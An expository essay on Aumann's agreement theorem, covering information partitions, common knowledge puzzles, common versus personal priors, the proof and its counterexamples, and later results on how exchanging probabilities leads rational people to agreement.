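# Aumann's agreement theorem: what it assumes, what it proves, and why rational people can still disagree

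## Probability, information and common knowledge before 1976

Aumann's agreement theorem is a result in probability theory about the beliefs of rational people, used mostly by economists and philosophers. Robert Aumann, a mathematician who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, proved it in a four-page paper, *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He showed that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are "common knowledge" between them, then those current probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. The usual summary is that rational people cannot agree to disagree.

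The summary sounds false because people who seem rational often disagree and know it. Whether the theorem conflicts with that experience depends on what its terms mean, especially "common knowledge", which is a much stronger condition than it sounds. Most of the ideas behind the theorem predate Aumann's paper.

### States, events and updating

A state is a full description of one way the world might be, in the respects relevant to the question. If someone draws one card from an ordinary pack, there are 52 states, one for each card. An event is a set of states. The event "the card is a heart" contains thirteen states, and it is true if the actual state is one of them.

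A person's prior is the set of probabilities she assigns before she receives any private information. It can reflect any information she already shares with the others, such as the fact that the pack is complete and well shuffled. Her posterior for an event is the probability she assigns to it after taking her private information into account. The rule for getting from prior to posterior is called conditionalization. When she learns B and nothing more, her new probability of an event A is her old probability of A given B.

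P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (1998), in *Agreeing to disagree*, use the card to illustrate this. Two people each give the queen of hearts a prior of 1/52. One sees that the card is red. Red cards had a prior of 26/52, so her posterior is 1/52 divided by 26/52, which is 1/26. The other sees that the card is a heart, and the same calculation gives him 1/13. They now disagree, though neither has made a mistake. Correct updating can also make people more confident of something false, as it does for both observers if the card is really the five of hearts.

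### What a person can tell apart

The standard way to represent what each person could have learned, which is needed to reason about what people know of each other's knowledge, is an information partition. It divides the states into cells, and the person learns which cell contains the true state and nothing more.

Suppose somebody rolls a fair die out of sight. Ann will be told only which pair contains the roll: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 5 and 6. Bob will be told if the roll was 1 or if it was 4, but he won't be able to tell 2 from 3, or 5 from 6. The table shows their partitions and two more built from them.

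| Partition | Cells |
|---|---|
| Ann's | {1, 2} {3, 4} {5, 6} |
| Bob's | {1} {2, 3} {4} {5, 6} |
| Join | {1} {2} {3} {4} {5, 6} |
| Meet | {1, 2, 3, 4} {5, 6} |

A person knows an event when her whole cell lies inside it. If the roll is 3, Ann's cell is {3, 4}, so she knows that the roll is at least 3, but not whether it is odd. Bob's cell is {2, 3}. The event "at least 3" had a prior of 2/3, and its posterior is 1 for Ann and 1/2 for Bob.

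The join is the coarsest partition that is finer than both. Its cells are the overlaps between a cell of Ann's and a cell of Bob's, and they represent what the two would know if they pooled their information. If the roll is 3, Ann knows it is 3 or 4 and Bob knows it is 2 or 3, so together they would know it is 3. Even after pooling, they could not tell a 5 from a 6.

The meet goes the other way. It is the finest partition that is coarser than both, and one builds it by gluing together any cells that overlap. Ann's {1, 2} shares the state 2 with Bob's {2, 3}, which shares the state 3 with Ann's {3, 4}, so all four numbers end up in one cell. The cell {5, 6} overlaps with nothing else and stays as it is. (Some writers order partitions the opposite way and swap the two names.)

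Partitions require strong assumptions about knowledge. Collins, in *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, reduces these to two conditions: the true state always lies in the person's cell, and she would have the same cell at every state within it. People in the model therefore know only true things, know that they know them, and know when they don't know something. Real people often don't realize that they don't know something, because they have never thought of the question. The model also assumes that Ann and Bob understand each other's situation. Bob does not know which report Ann heard, but he knows which report she would hear for each roll.

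### Three hats

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has privately heard that the instructor will be late. The instructor's lateness is then mutual knowledge, but each student may think that she alone knows about it. It becomes common knowledge once one of them says it aloud.

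An old puzzle shows that the upper levels of this tower make a practical difference. Three girls, all excellent reasoners, sit in a circle wearing hats. Each hat is red or white, and each girl sees the other two hats but not her own. All three hats are red. A teacher goes round the circle and asks each girl in turn whether she can name the colour of her own hat. The penalty for a wrong answer is large enough to discourage guessing. Every girl passes, and would go on passing however often the teacher asked.

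Then the teacher announces that at least one hat is red. Each girl already knows this, because she can see two red hats. The teacher asks each girl in turn again. The first two girls pass, and the third says that her hat is red.

Graham (2005), in *Hats*, explains the change with partitions. There are eight states, written as strings such as RWR, which give the hats of the first, second and third girl in that order. Each girl's cells are pairs of states that differ only in her own hat. At RRR the first girl cannot exclude WRR. If the state were WRR, the second girl could not exclude WWR, and if it were WWR, the third girl could not exclude WWW. All three girls know that there is a red hat, and all know that all know it. But they do not all know that all know that all know it, because the first girl cannot rule out that the second cannot rule out that the third thinks all the hats might be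 white.

The announcement supplies the missing floors, since everyone hears it and sees everyone else hearing it. From then on, each pass is informative too.

| What happens | States it rules out | States that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher announces a red hat | WWW | RWW, WRW, WWR, RRW, RWR, WRR, RRR |
| The first girl passes | RWW | WRW, WWR, RRW, RWR, WRR, RRR |
| The second girl passes | WRW, RRW | WWR, RWR, WRR, RRR |

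If the first girl had seen two white hats, she would have known that hers was red, so her pass removes RWW. The second girl would also have seen two white hats at WRW and known her colour. At RRW she would have known it too, because the only alternative was RWW, which the first girl's pass had removed. Her pass therefore removes both WRW and RRW, and in all four remaining states the third hat is red. Before the announcement, the girls had learned nothing from the same passes, because each girl would have passed in all eight states.

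The third girl's answer adds no information, because anyone following the argument already knew that her hat was red and knew that the others knew it. The other two girls will keep passing for ever, since the first still cannot tell RRR from WRR and the second cannot tell RRR from RWR.

The puzzle works for any number of players. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) describes a version in which a hundred children have muddy foreheads. A teacher announces that at least one forehead is muddy, then repeatedly asks all the children at once to stand if they know their own is. No one stands for the first ninety-nine requests, and at the hundredth they all do. Each round in which no one stands raises by one the minimum number of muddy children that is common knowledge. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a puzzle of this type in 1953 and remarked that it was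 already well known.

### An endless chain with a finite test

Philosophers came to common knowledge through the study of conventions. Two drivers who keep to the right need more than habit. Each relies on the other to keep right, and also relies on the other driver to be relying on them. David Hume noticed part of this in 1740, but David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in his book *Convention* (1969). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis saw two difficulties with an infinite chain of "knows that". Nobody can check infinitely many conditions, and no finite mind can hold infinitely many thoughts.

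Lewis answered the first difficulty by looking for something public from which the whole chain follows, such as the teacher's announcement. Everyone present has reason to believe that she made it, and her making it gives everyone reason to believe both that everyone else has reason to believe she made it and that there is a red hat. If the girls also know that they share standards of reasoning and background information, each can expect the others to infer whatever she infers from the announcement, and to expect the same of her. These conditions generate every level of the chain. Lewis answered the second difficulty by saying that the chain consists of reasons to believe, which people can have without ever thinking them through. His account was therefore about belief, and he later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because what people commonly believe in this sense may be false.

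Aumann's treatment is narrower and easier to calculate with. He replaced the chain with a test that uses only the meet. An event is common knowledge at a state if the cell of the meet containing that state lies wholly inside the event. The sociologist Morris Friedell had given a mathematical analysis in a 1967 report, before either Lewis or Aumann, but economists took up Aumann's version. Some philosophers hold that Lewis and Aumann described entirely different things.

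The die example helps explain why one cell of a partition can replace an infinite chain of statements about who knows what. If the roll is 1, Ann's cell is {1, 2} and Bob's is {1}, so both know that the event "3 or less" has occurred. Ann also knows that Bob knows it, because even if the roll were 2, his cell would be {2, 3}. Bob knows that Ann knows it, because he knows the roll is 1. But Ann does not know that Bob knows that she knows it. As far as she can tell, the roll could be 2; if it were 2, Bob could not exclude 3; and if it were 3, Ann could not exclude 4, which is outside the event. The chain therefore breaks at this step, even though both of them know that the roll is not 4.

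The general argument uses the same kind of walk, starting from the true state. Ann knows an event if every step within her cell stays inside the event. She knows that Bob knows it if a step within her cell, followed by a step within Bob's cell at the new state, always ends inside the event. Each further "knows that" adds one more step. One state is reachable from another if finitely many such steps connect them, so an event is common knowledge exactly when it contains every state reachable from the true one.

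The states reachable from the true state form a cell of the meet. A walk that enters one of Ann's or Bob's cells can continue to any other state in that cell, so the set of reachable states contains each of their cells either entirely or not at all. It is the smallest such set containing the true state, because any other must also include every state the walk can reach. If the roll is 1, the reachable states are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it is common knowledge that the roll is 4 or less, but no more precise fact about the roll is common knowledge.

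Collins pictures this as a field crossed by red and blue fences. The red fences mark off Ann's cells and the blue ones mark off Bob's. A walker may climb any fence that stands alone, but must stop where a red and a blue fence run along the same line. The doubled fences enclose what is common knowledge. In the hats puzzle, before the teacher speaks, the only doubled fences are at the edge of the field, so the walker can reach every state from every other, and the girls have no common knowledge about the hats.

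### Personal priors and shared ones

These ideas concern information and leave open where the priors come from. Aumann inherited two conflicting views on that question.

The statistician Leonard Savage set out a theory of personal probability in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. In the 1972 edition he still considered it the best way yet found to understand the sound uses of probability. On this view, a probability is a fact about a person that her choices reveal. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, 70 of them red, and she is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains tomorrow and winning the same prize if a ball drawn from the urn is red. Then her probability for rain is 0.7. Savage laid down seven postulates that reasonable preferences should satisfy, and showed that anyone who satisfies them acts as though she had definite probabilities and weighed outcomes by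 them. Economists had recently begun to base theories on agents who maximize expected utility. According to Zappia's *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, it was Savage who made a compelling case for treating such agents' beliefs as personal probabilities.

The postulates require a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but not with anyone else's. If a second person with the same evidence puts the chance of rain at 0.3, both people can still satisfy Savage's postulates. A long run of shared observations will normally bring their probabilities closer together, but the theory does not require them to start with the same ones.

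The economist John Harsanyi came to the question through game theory. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two competing firms that don't know each other's costs. The price the first firm should set depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, what it believes the second firm believes about that belief, and so on. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress.

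He avoided the regress by imagining a lottery held before play begins. The lottery fixes each firm's costs and how much each firm learns about the other. Both firms know the probabilities that govern the lottery, but each sees only its own part of the result and conditionalizes on it. Beliefs about beliefs, at every level, can then be calculated from a single "basic probability distribution". The die game has the same structure, since Ann and Bob share a prior and reach different probabilities because of the partial reports they receive.

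Some collections of beliefs cannot come from such a lottery. In Part III of *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players* (1968), Harsanyi called a game consistent if its players' beliefs can come from one and inconsistent otherwise. He recommended that modelers use consistent games unless they had special reasons not to. Aumann drew a stronger principle from Harsanyi's work, that differences between people's probabilities should be traced only to differences in their information, so two people who had always had the same information would have no rational ground for differing. Economists came to call this the Harsanyi doctrine and have argued over it ever since.

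On Savage's view, the forecasters who say 0.7 and 0.3 may simply have different priors. On Harsanyi's, one of them has seen something the other has not, or at least one of them has reasoned badly. Aumann's theorem follows Harsanyi in assuming a common prior.

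## Aumann's theorem and its proof (1976)

Aumann first raised the question of agreement in a 1974 paper on game theory and answered it two years later. He published the answer "with some diffidence", because the mathematics is trivial once one has the right framework. That framework consists of states, partitions and common knowledge, and with it the proof takes only a few lines.

### The statement

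Ann and Bob have a common prior, P. Each has an information partition, and every cell in the join of the two partitions has positive probability under P. Ann's posterior for an event A is P(A | Ann's cell), and Bob's is P(A | Bob's cell). Ann's posterior can vary from state to state because her cell does. "Ann's posterior for A is 1/2" is therefore an event, the set of states at which her posterior equals 1/2, so we can ask whether Bob knows it and whether it is common knowledge.

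The theorem is that if, at the true state, it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for A is q and Bob's is r, then q = r.

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Common prior | People who would have given different probabilities before they learned anything privately |
| Information partitions | People who take something false for knowledge, or who don't realize that there is something they don't know |
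| Positive probability for every cell of the join | Reports, or combinations of reports, to which the prior gave no chance |
| Conditionalization | Posteriors that result from miscalculation, bias or wishful thinking |
| Common knowledge of the posteriors | People who know each other's numbers, but not at every level of "knows that the other knows" |

Disagreement can return without the positive-probability condition. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) gives an example with four states, a, b, c and d. Alice and Bob both start certain that the state is d. Alice then learns whether the state is in {a, d} or {b, c}, and Bob learns whether it is d or one of the other three.

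Suppose the state is b. Alice and Bob have each learned something they had given probability 0, so they can't update by Bayes' rule, which would require dividing by zero. Alice becomes certain of b and Bob becomes certain of c, so she gives b a probability of 1 and he gives it 0. Alice is certain that Bob gives it 0, because he would do so at every state. Bob is certain that Alice gives it 1, because he is certain of c, and at c she would have the same cell and the same belief. The same reasoning applies at higher levels, so each is certain that they disagree, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

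Being certain here means assigning probability 1, which is weaker than knowing. Bob's cell still contains a, and at a Alice would have been certain of d. Under Aumann's condition that every cell of the join has positive probability, anyone who is certain of the other's posterior also knows it.

The condition also excludes some ordinary kinds of evidence. For example, if Ann reads a perfectly precise thermometer, each exact reading may have probability zero. The economist Lars Tyge Nielsen extended the theorem to such cases in 1984. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, state a version that holds in any probability space. Instead of a partition, each person has a collection of the events whose occurrence she can determine. If the two posteriors are common knowledge on some event of positive probability, they are equal.

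### The proof

A new version of the die game illustrates the proof. Somebody rolls a fair die out of sight. Ann learns whether the roll is 3 or less, so her cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Bob learns whether the roll is one of 1, 4 and 5, so his cells are {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 6}. Let A be the event that the roll is 1 or 6. Each of the four cells contains exactly one of those two numbers, so both posteriors for A are 1/3 whatever the roll, and are therefore common knowledge.

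The general argument runs like this:

1. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. M is a union of Ann's cells, which do not overlap. Call them C1, C2 and so on. (In the die game M contains all six numbers, C1 is {1, 2, 3} and C2 is {4, 5, 6}.)
2. It is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is q, so her posterior is q at every state in M. For each of her cells in M, then, P(A and C) / P(C) = q.
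3. Multiplying by P(C) gives P(A and C) = q × P(C). (For either of Ann's cells, 1/6 = 1/3 × 1/2.)
4. Adding these equations over all of Ann's cells in M gives P(A and M) = q × P(M). (In the die game, 1/3 = 1/3 × 1.)
5. M is also a union of Bob's cells, and his posterior is r throughout M. The same steps give P(A and M) = r × P(M).
6. P(M) is positive, so both q and r equal P(A and M) / P(M), which is the probability of A given M. Therefore q = r.

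The proof relies on the fact that the probability of A given M is a weighted average of Ann's posteriors in the cells that make up M. If all those posteriors are the same number, the average is that number too. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains this in terms of one person's beliefs. If you know only that the state is in M, and you know that your probability for A will be q whatever you learn next, then your probability for A must already be q.

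The proof uses the common prior when it compares Ann's equation with Bob's. If Bob had a different prior, his equation would still hold, but it would give his own probability of A given M, which need not match hers. The argument also works for more than two people, since it can be repeated for each additional person. Aaronson gives the proof for expected values as well as probabilities of events, so if Ann's and Bob's estimates of tomorrow's temperature are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal.

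The last step also shows that the number Ann and Bob agree on is the probability a third person with the same prior would give to A if she knew only what is common knowledge between them. In the die game, nothing about the roll is common knowledge, so the agreed 1/3 is the prior probability of a 1 or a 6. Ann and Bob have each learned something about the roll, but neither report on its own changes the probability of A. Common knowledge of posteriors is a demanding condition because it can hold only where what each person knows beyond the common knowledge does not change that person's probability for A.

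### Knowing each other's numbers

The theorem fails if Ann and Bob merely know each other's posteriors. Aumann showed this with an example that has four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. The event A is {α, δ}, and the true state is α.

| State | Ann's cell | Ann's posterior for A | Bob's cell | Bob's posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| β | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
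| γ | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| δ | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {δ} | 1 |

At α, Ann's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Bob knows hers because it is 1/2 at every state. Ann knows his because she knows that the state is α or β, and his posterior is 1/3 at both. So each knows both posteriors, and they still disagree, though neither has made a mistake.

Ann and Bob lack the next level of knowledge, because Bob does not know that Ann knows his posterior. He cannot exclude γ, and at γ Ann could not exclude δ, where Bob's posterior would be 1.

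The same walk from α to δ shows where the proof fails. The meet has only one cell, which contains all four states. Ann's posterior is constant across it, so her half of the argument still works and gives 1/2 as the probability of A given M. Bob's posterior is 1/3 at three of the states and 1 at the fourth, so no single number r fits his equations. His posteriors still average to 1/2, since 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, but this average is not his posterior at α.

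No finite number of levels of mutual knowledge is enough to guarantee agreement. For any finite level, one can build an example, with enough states, in which two people's posteriors differ and are mutual knowledge up to that level but are not common knowledge.

### Do Ann and Bob have to know each other's partitions?

In the four-state example, Ann works out Bob's posterior from her own cell, which she seems able to do only if she knows what Bob would have learned at α and at β. Bob, in turn, would have to know that she knows this, and so on. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* accordingly lists common knowledge of the partitions among the theorem's conditions. This condition sounds outlandish for real people, who rarely know what someone else would have seen in every possible circumstance.

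Aumann acknowledged the assumption but argued that it involves no loss of generality, because a full description of a state includes how each person gets information. If Ann is unsure whether Bob has read a certain report, then there are states in which he has read it and states in which he hasn't, and she can't tell which kind she is in. Her doubt about Bob's partition is then a doubt about which state is the true one.

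An example at the end of his paper shows what this involves. Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that a coin will land heads on its next toss. They start out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, and each makes some tosses in private. Someone who has seen one head will then estimate 2/3, as will someone who has seen three heads and a tail. One tail gives 1/3, as do three tails and a head. So if Ann hears "1/3" from Bob and doesn't know how many times he tossed the coin, she can't tell how much evidence his estimate is based on. Aumann deals with this by making the number of tosses part of the state, so that Ann can weigh Bob's estimate using her prior for how many tosses he would get.

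This remedy makes the assumption about partitions harmless only by making the common prior cover much more. Ann and Bob must now start with the same probabilities for how many tosses each of them would make, as well as for the bias of the coin. In a real argument, the two sides would need to share a prior about who reads what, who talks to whom and how reliable each source is.

Moscati (2007), in *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions*, accepts Aumann's conclusion but not this argument for it. Once a state specifies what Bob has learned about the coin, Ann may still be unsure what Bob knows about her information. Settling that means splitting the states again, and the splitting may never end. As Aumann and others later showed, even with two people and one yes-or-no question, a set of states that settles every such doubt must contain as many states as there are points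 on a line.

Moscati relies instead on the model's own definition of knowledge, which says that a person knows every event that contains her cell. In the four-state example, "Bob's posterior is 1/3" is the set {α, β, γ}. Ann's cell at α is {α, β}, which lies inside that set, so she knows the event however it is described. The derivation uses no separate premise about whether she knows Bob's partition.

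Moscati grants that real knowledge doesn't work like this. Someone may know that a triangle has equal sides without realizing that it has equal angles, although in ordinary geometry the same triangles have both properties. In the model, a person who knows one automatically knows the other. I think this answers the complaint as an objection to the proof, which has no gap. But the complaint is still a good reason to doubt that the theorem applies to a particular pair of people, who may have no idea what evidence the other would have had in other circumstances.

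### How Aumann read the result

The theorem implies that if Ann and Bob give different probabilities, and those probabilities are common knowledge, then at least one of the other assumptions must be false. Aumann pointed out that people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He thought this might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view that different probabilities should come only from different information.

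Aumann did not think the evidence conclusive, because people who respect each other's intelligence may still believe that the other has made errors in arriving at a posterior. He had in mind systematic biases of the kind the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, rather than slips of arithmetic. Tversky had also suggested to him in conversation that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think.

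This explanation does not require anyone to actually be biased. Suppose Ann and Bob both conditionalize perfectly, but Bob suspects that Ann plays down bad news. When she tells him that a project has a 0.8 chance of success, he can attribute some of her confidence to bias and stay at 0.5. Aumann's model rules out this suspicion because Ann's posterior at every state is the one that correct updating would give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can disagree openly if it is not common knowledge that they all conditionalize.

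According to the same entry, it seems ad hoc in some cases to suppose that common knowledge has failed, and it is unclear why such failures should be the general explanation for differences of opinion. Two colleagues who have worked together for years may be confident of each other's judgement and still disagree. Aumann's 1976 paper offers failures of common knowledge as a possible explanation for disagreement, but gives no evidence of how often that explanation is correct.

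Aumann also suggested that the theorem could serve as a theoretical foundation for the methods researchers had been developing to reconcile the probabilities of different experts. One such method is the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. He thought that much of this work implicitly assumed the Harsanyi doctrine, because experts have a reason to move towards another's estimate if it reflects information they lack, but not if it reflects only an "innate" difference in priors. He expected that people who kept exchanging posteriors would end up with equal ones, and other economists proved this in 1982 for a finite number of states.

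### What Aumann did not prove

People can agree on a probability that is a poor guide to the truth. In the new die game, suppose the roll is 1. The event A has then occurred, yet Ann and Bob both give it a probability of only 1/3. If they pooled their reports, they would know that the roll is 1, because Ann knows that it is 1, 2 or 3 and Bob knows that it is 1, 4 or 5. Whatever the roll, pooling would let them work out whether A had occurred. Their agreement also doesn't show that their prior is correct. If the die is loaded and neither of them suspects it, they will agree on a wrong number.

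People who agree on the probability of A can still have different evidence and different opinions about other events. Neither Ann nor Bob knows which report the other heard. If the roll is 1, Ann gives probability 1 to a roll of 3 or less, while Bob gives it 1/3. This is consistent with the theorem because Bob doesn't know Ann's probability for that event. The theorem also doesn't cover preferences, so two people can agree on the chance of rain while one hopes for rain and the other hopes it stays dry.

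Two people can even have common knowledge that they disagree. Suppose Bob has looked at a tossed coin and Ann hasn't. Her probability for heads is 1/2 and his is either 0 or 1. Both know that the two numbers differ, both know that they both know it, and so on. But Bob's number is not common knowledge, and with a common prior, it cannot be common knowledge whose number is higher. If Ann's posterior were above Bob's at every state in M, her average over M would also be above his, but both averages equal the probability of A given M.

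This matters for real disputes, where the parties usually think they know which of them is more confident. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* argues that the theorem has little bearing on such disputes because its conditions are so hard to meet. The most obvious way for two people to make their posteriors common knowledge is to tell each other all of their evidence, and then they would agree even without the theorem. Until they do that or something equivalent, honest people with a common prior can rationally disagree, perhaps indefinitely if there is too much evidence to convey. Aaronson adds that each person's honesty and rationality must also be common knowledge.

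A commenter on the LessWrong post thought this excused people too easily. The commenter argued that people in an argument usually feel certain that they disagree and take the disagreement to be common knowledge. If their evidence were too complicated to exchange, both should rationally become less sure of their own opinions. The post's author replied that such disputes can also come from different priors, or from errors and shortcuts in reasoning, and that people have no general method for removing either cause.

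## How exchanging opinions leads to agreement (from 1982)

Aumann's theorem assumes that people's posteriors are already common knowledge and doesn't explain how they become so. He sketched an answer at the end of his 1976 paper, using a coin of unknown bias. If Ann tosses it once and gets heads, and Bob tosses it once and gets tails, she announces a probability of 2/3 for heads on the next toss and he announces 1/3. Each can then work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

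Agreement takes longer if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin. Suppose Ann saw three heads and a tail, and Bob saw three tails and a head. They again announce 2/3 and 1/3, but a single toss could also have produced either number, so they have to keep revising and announcing their estimates.

The steps are easy to calculate if each person got either one toss or four, independently and with equal probability, and both speak at the same time. Given what Ann has seen, the odds are 21 to 8 that Bob's 1/3 came from a single tail rather than from a head and three tails. Her estimate would be 4/7 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, and weighting these by the odds gives 16/29, or about 0.55. By the same reasoning, Bob gets about 0.45. When they announce these numbers, Bob can tell that Ann tossed four times, because she would have said about 0.48 if she had tossed only once.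 Ann can tell the same about him. They now know that there were four heads and four tails in all, so both say 1/2.

### The procedure

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this always works when the information partitions are finite. The two economists had come across Aumann's paper in 1977 and couldn't believe it, and neither could their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). Their procedure runs as follows:

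1. Ann announces her posterior for A.
2. Bob works out at which states she would have announced that number, and discards all other states.
3. Bob updates on what is left of his cell and announces his own posterior.
4. Ann discards the states at which he would have announced a different number, updates, and announces again.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until neither could learn anything from the other's next announcement.

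Both have to be honest, and both have to keep track of what every earlier announcement would have taught the other at every state.

The procedure must stop if there are finitely many states. Whenever a listener learns something from an announcement, at least one of the listener's cells splits, and this can't continue forever because no cell can be smaller than a single state. Eventually neither person's announcement would split any of the other's cells. Ann's posterior is then the same throughout each of Bob's cells, as it always is throughout each of her own. It is therefore the same at all states connected by a chain of overlapping cells, which makes it common knowledge. The same is true of Bob's posterior, so the two are equal by Aumann's theorem.

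One announcement is usually not enough to reach agreement. When Ann states her posterior, she makes her current posterior common knowledge, but she may revise it after hearing Bob's reply.

Aumann's example with four equally likely states illustrates the procedure. The event A is {α, δ}, and the true state is α. Ann's cells are {α, β} and {γ, δ}, and Bob's are {α, β, γ} and {δ}.

| Announcement | Where the speaker would have said something else | States that remain |
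|---|---|---|
| Ann announces 1/2 | Nowhere | α, β, γ, δ |
| Bob announces 1/3 | At δ he would have said 1 | α, β, γ |
| Ann announces 1/2 | At γ she would have said 0 | α, β |
| Bob announces 1/2 | Nowhere | α, β |

Ann announces 1/2 twice, but only the second announcement gives Bob new information. Bob's 1/3 has ruled out δ, so if the state were γ, Ann would now know that A was false and announce 0. When she repeats 1/2, Bob learns that the state is not γ. Only α and β remain, so he changes his number to 1/2.

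### Hearing only a summary

In larger groups, people often hear a summary of everyone's opinions rather than the individual numbers, as in the Delphi technique. Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page analyzed this case in 1986 and later ran laboratory experiments on such exchanges. *Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson 2002) describes their result as covering any sum of strictly monotonic functions of the individual estimates. The average is the simplest example. If the average of the group's posteriors is common knowledge, everyone has the same posterior. In a finite model, announcing the average repeatedly eventually makes it common knowledge.

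This is surprising, because an average of 1/2 could come from a group split between 0.1 and 0.9. To see why common knowledge excludes that, take the cell M of the meet that contains the true state, and suppose Ann's posterior varies within M. Because her evidence is about A, her posterior will be higher on average at the states in M where A is true than at those where it is false. The same holds for everyone else whose posterior varies, so the group's average would also be higher, on average, where A is true. But if the group's average is common knowledge, it is the same throughout M. So nobody's posterior can vary within M, which means that all the posteriors are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies.

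### What a rational exchange can look like

The 1982 paper also shows that, for any number n, Ann and Bob can repeat the same two conflicting probabilities for n−1 rounds and then agree in round n. Until that last round, they would seem to an observer to be ignoring each other.

*Rational Dialogues* includes an example of this kind, whose weights become whole numbers when multiplied by 36. Somebody draws one of 3,280 tickets at random. Each ticket belongs to a row and a column of the table below, and has the event A marked as true or false. Ann learns the ticket's row and Bob learns its column.

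| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 27 true, 9 false | | | | |
| Row 2 | | 27 true | 9 false | | |
| Row 3 | 72 false | 216 true | | | |
| Row 4 | | | 3 true | | 1 false |
| Row 5 | | 729 false | | 2,187 true | |

The ticket comes from row 1 and column 1. Ann says 3/4, and Bob learns nothing from this because A is true on three quarters of the tickets in every row. Bob says 1/4, which rules out columns 4 and 5, where he would have said 1 or 0. Without those columns, Ann would be certain about A in rows 4 and 5, so she rules out both rows when she says 3/4 again. Bob repeats 1/4, which rules out columns 2 and 3 in the same way. Ann says 3/4 a third time, which rules out row 3. Only the top left cell is left, so Bob now says 3/4.

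Bob takes three turns to agree with Ann, even though nothing he knows would have changed her mind. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis compare such exchanges to Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates already knows the answer and the other speaker may at first move further from it.

The two economists then proved that any finite series of numbers could come from two rational people with a common prior, provided that if either says 0 or 1, the other agrees at once. For instance, Ann and Bob could both say 1/4 for several rounds and then both jump to 3/4. The proof works backwards from the end of the conversation. To add a number at the beginning, they add new states to each of the first speaker's cells, with A true at some and false at others, in proportions that give her the required posterior in every cell, so her announcement reveals nothing. The listener would be certain about A at any of the new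 states, so a reply other than 0 or 1 rules them all out, and the rest of the conversation goes ahead as before.

So a transcript of numbers alone almost never proves that somebody was irrational. It can still be very improbable. Imagine an outsider who shares the prior and has heard everything said so far. When Ann says 3/4, the outsider's probability for A also becomes 3/4, because every cell Ann might have gives that number. The outsider must also expect Bob's next number to be 3/4 on average. Bob can't go above 1, so the chance that he replies 1/4 is at most 1/3. When he does say 1/4, the chance that Ann goes back to 3/4 is also at most 1/3. Each further round of this stand-off is therefore at most one ninth as likely as the conversation up to that point. In the ticket example, the prior chance of the top left cell is 36 in 3,280, or about 1 in 91. Rational people with a common prior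 can have long stand-offs, but they should have very few of them. (Aaronson later put a limit on the number of messages needed for approximate agreement.)

An endless conversation would reveal more than a finite one. *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors* (Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet, 2022) studies exchanges in which both people state their probabilities at the same time in every round. It leaves aside conversations with a prior probability of zero and considers stated probabilities that stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. Such a conversation is compatible with a common prior exactly when the total movement in each person's probability and the sum of the gaps between the two probabilities over all rounds are both finite.

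Gaps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so they pass the test. Gaps of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on add up to infinity, so two people whose numbers approach each other that slowly can't have a common prior, even if both sequences approach the same limit and each would be reasonable for someone learning alone. The test can't be used on a real argument, however, because Di Tillio and colleagues also show that every finite part of a conversation fits some common prior.

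### Predicting the other person's reply

Hanson's result applies in the middle of a conversation. If Ann and Bob have a common prior, Ann can't tell Bob whether his next estimate will be higher or lower than her current one.

Ann may well know privately whether Bob's posterior is higher or lower than hers. In the four-state example, before anyone has spoken, Ann knows at α that Bob's posterior is 1/3, lower than her own 1/2. If the state were γ or δ, she would give equal chances to his posterior being 1/3 or 1, and so would expect it to be higher than hers. Suppose she now tells him, "I expect your number to be lower than mine." Bob infers that the state is α or β, and his posterior rises to 1/2, the same as hers, so her prediction is no longer true.

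The proof uses the same averaging as Aumann's. Let M be the set of states reachable through Ann's cells now and Bob's cells after he has heard her prediction. Averaged over M, Ann's estimates, Bob's later estimates, and her expectations of his later estimates all equal the probability of A given M. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann expects Bob's later estimate to be at least as high as hers. Then the expected difference is never negative in M, and since it averages zero, it must be zero everywhere in M. Ann can therefore consistently tell Bob only that she expects no difference in either direction.

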